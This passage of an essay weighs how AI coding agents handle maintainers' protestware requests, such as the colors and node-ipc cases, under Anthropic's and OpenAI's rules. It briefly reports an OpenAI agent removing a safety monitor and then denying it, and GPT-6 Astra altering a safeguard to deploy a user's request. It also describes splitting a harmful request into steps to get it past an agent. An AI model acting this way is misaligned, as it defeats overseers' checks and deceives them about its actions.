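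Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lead to the same answer about node-ipc's file-wiping code. They differ more in how an agent reaches it. Under Anthropic's approach the agent weighs the harm, while under OpenAI's the answer depends more on which level of rule applies.

### Do models follow these rules?

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin also mentions that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

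Refusal rates depend a good deal on the test setting. In one test in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests. In another, it worked inside Claude Code and refused only about 78% of requests for things such as malware and covert monitoring software. Anthropic has released several newer models since, so these figures may not match what current models do.

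A request for malware is easier to recognize than a request like Squires's, in which an owner asks to publish version 1.4.1 of his own package. His request is worded normally and comes from a genuine account, and the agent has probably published a dozen good releases for him before. In OpenAI's replays of past coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra altered a safeguard to deploy what a user had asked for. An eager agent may be more likely to help Squires than to notice that his change is harmful.

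### What the agent should do for each request

If an owner wants to stop maintaining a project, the agent should help without asking why. It can write the announcement, mark the repository as read-only, deprecate the package and list forks or alternatives. It might also ask whether somebody else should take over. For the colors package, DABH was the obvious candidate.

The agent should also help an owner withdraw a package, within the registry's rules. If the rules don't allow removal, the agent shouldn't look for a way around them, such as publishing an empty patch release. It can suggest a notice period and, if it knows how many other packages will break, it should tell the owner. Neither step is needed if nobody uses the package.

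If the owner wants to add a message, such as a protest, the agent should usually agree but consider where it will appear. A banner in the README, a note in the release announcement or a deprecation warning harms nobody. Cheong and colleagues recommend protesting in documentation for this reason, and Fan and colleagues propose that GitHub give maintainers a standard file for protest, like the one projects already use for security policies. If the owner wants the program itself to display a message, the agent should document the change and release it as a new major version. A message shown during installation, as in es5-ext, would now reach fewer people because npm blocks install scripts by default.

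An agent should refuse to break function in a release that users will receive automatically. It doesn't have to refuse everything connected with the idea, and it could offer Squires quite a lot:

- a deprecation warning on every version of colors, in his own words, asking companies to pay or fork the project
- a version 2.0.0 that prints an explanation and does nothing else, with release notes to match
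- a different licence for future versions

The warning would have appeared at every installation, on the screens of the companies he was angry with, without stopping any programs, though some companies would have ignored it. Cheong and colleagues note that the Affero General Public License can deter companies because it requires some of them to share their own code. Maintainers can also forbid particular uses, but then the software no longer meets the usual definition of open source. Neither licence change affects colors 1.4.0, which people may go on using under the MIT licence.

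If the owner asks for a change that destroys data, the agent should refuse the whole task, including harmless-looking parts such as looking up a user's country, once it knows what they are for. No version of the change would be acceptable, but the agent can still help the owner with a public statement about the war.

An owner may split a request into steps, either to get a harmful change past the agent or because people work that way. Squires might first ask for the loop on a separate branch, then for a new version number, then for a release. The agent can write the loop for a test and still decline to publish it. It also should not hand the release to another agent. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec tells GPT not to get around prohibitions by delegating.

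### Where reasonable people differ

Political messages can cause problems for users, although many people, including the Open Source Initiative, consider them harmless. Someone who installed a web framework has not agreed to political files on their desktop, and an employer may want to know how they got there. Messages aimed at Russia are a more serious worry. Since March 2022, Russians have risked prosecution for "discrediting" the armed forces, so a text file against the war, a small nuisance elsewhere, could put someone in danger if it appears on an office computer in Moscow. Miller and the maintainer of es5-ext presumably wanted to inform these users, not endanger them. An agent should at least raise this risk with the owner, and it could reasonably insist on a form that leaves nothing on the user's machine.

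People will also disagree about an owner who openly blocks certain users. Cheong and colleagues imagine a maintainer, Violet, who adds a few lines that stop her library from working in certain regions. If she does it in a patch release, her case is the same as that of the colors package. If she announces it months ahead and puts it in a new major version, she is arguably just declining to supply some people, which she could have done by never publishing the library. The objection is that she would be treating people differently because of where they live. An agent could reasonably help with the announced version and tell her that the package would no longer count as open source under the usual definition.

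The hardest disagreement is about what the agent should do after refusing. Squires still has his password and can publish the loop himself within minutes. The agent could warn DABH or report the plan to npm, and the case for a warning is strong because tens of thousands of packages are at risk. But an owner who vents to an agent may never act on it, and maintainers would be foolish to confide in a tool that reports them. The owner also hasn't authorized the agent to contact npm.

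One workable compromise is for a project to decide beforehand whom the agent works for. If Squires and DABH had agreed that it worked for both of them, it could have routinely told DABH about a refused release. Without such an agreement, the agent should refuse openly, record the refusal accurately where the project normally keeps its records, and not conceal it from another maintainer who asks. It should not lock the owner out, undo his commits or publish a repair on its own initiative, because those changes would also be unauthorized, even if the agent had the access to make them.
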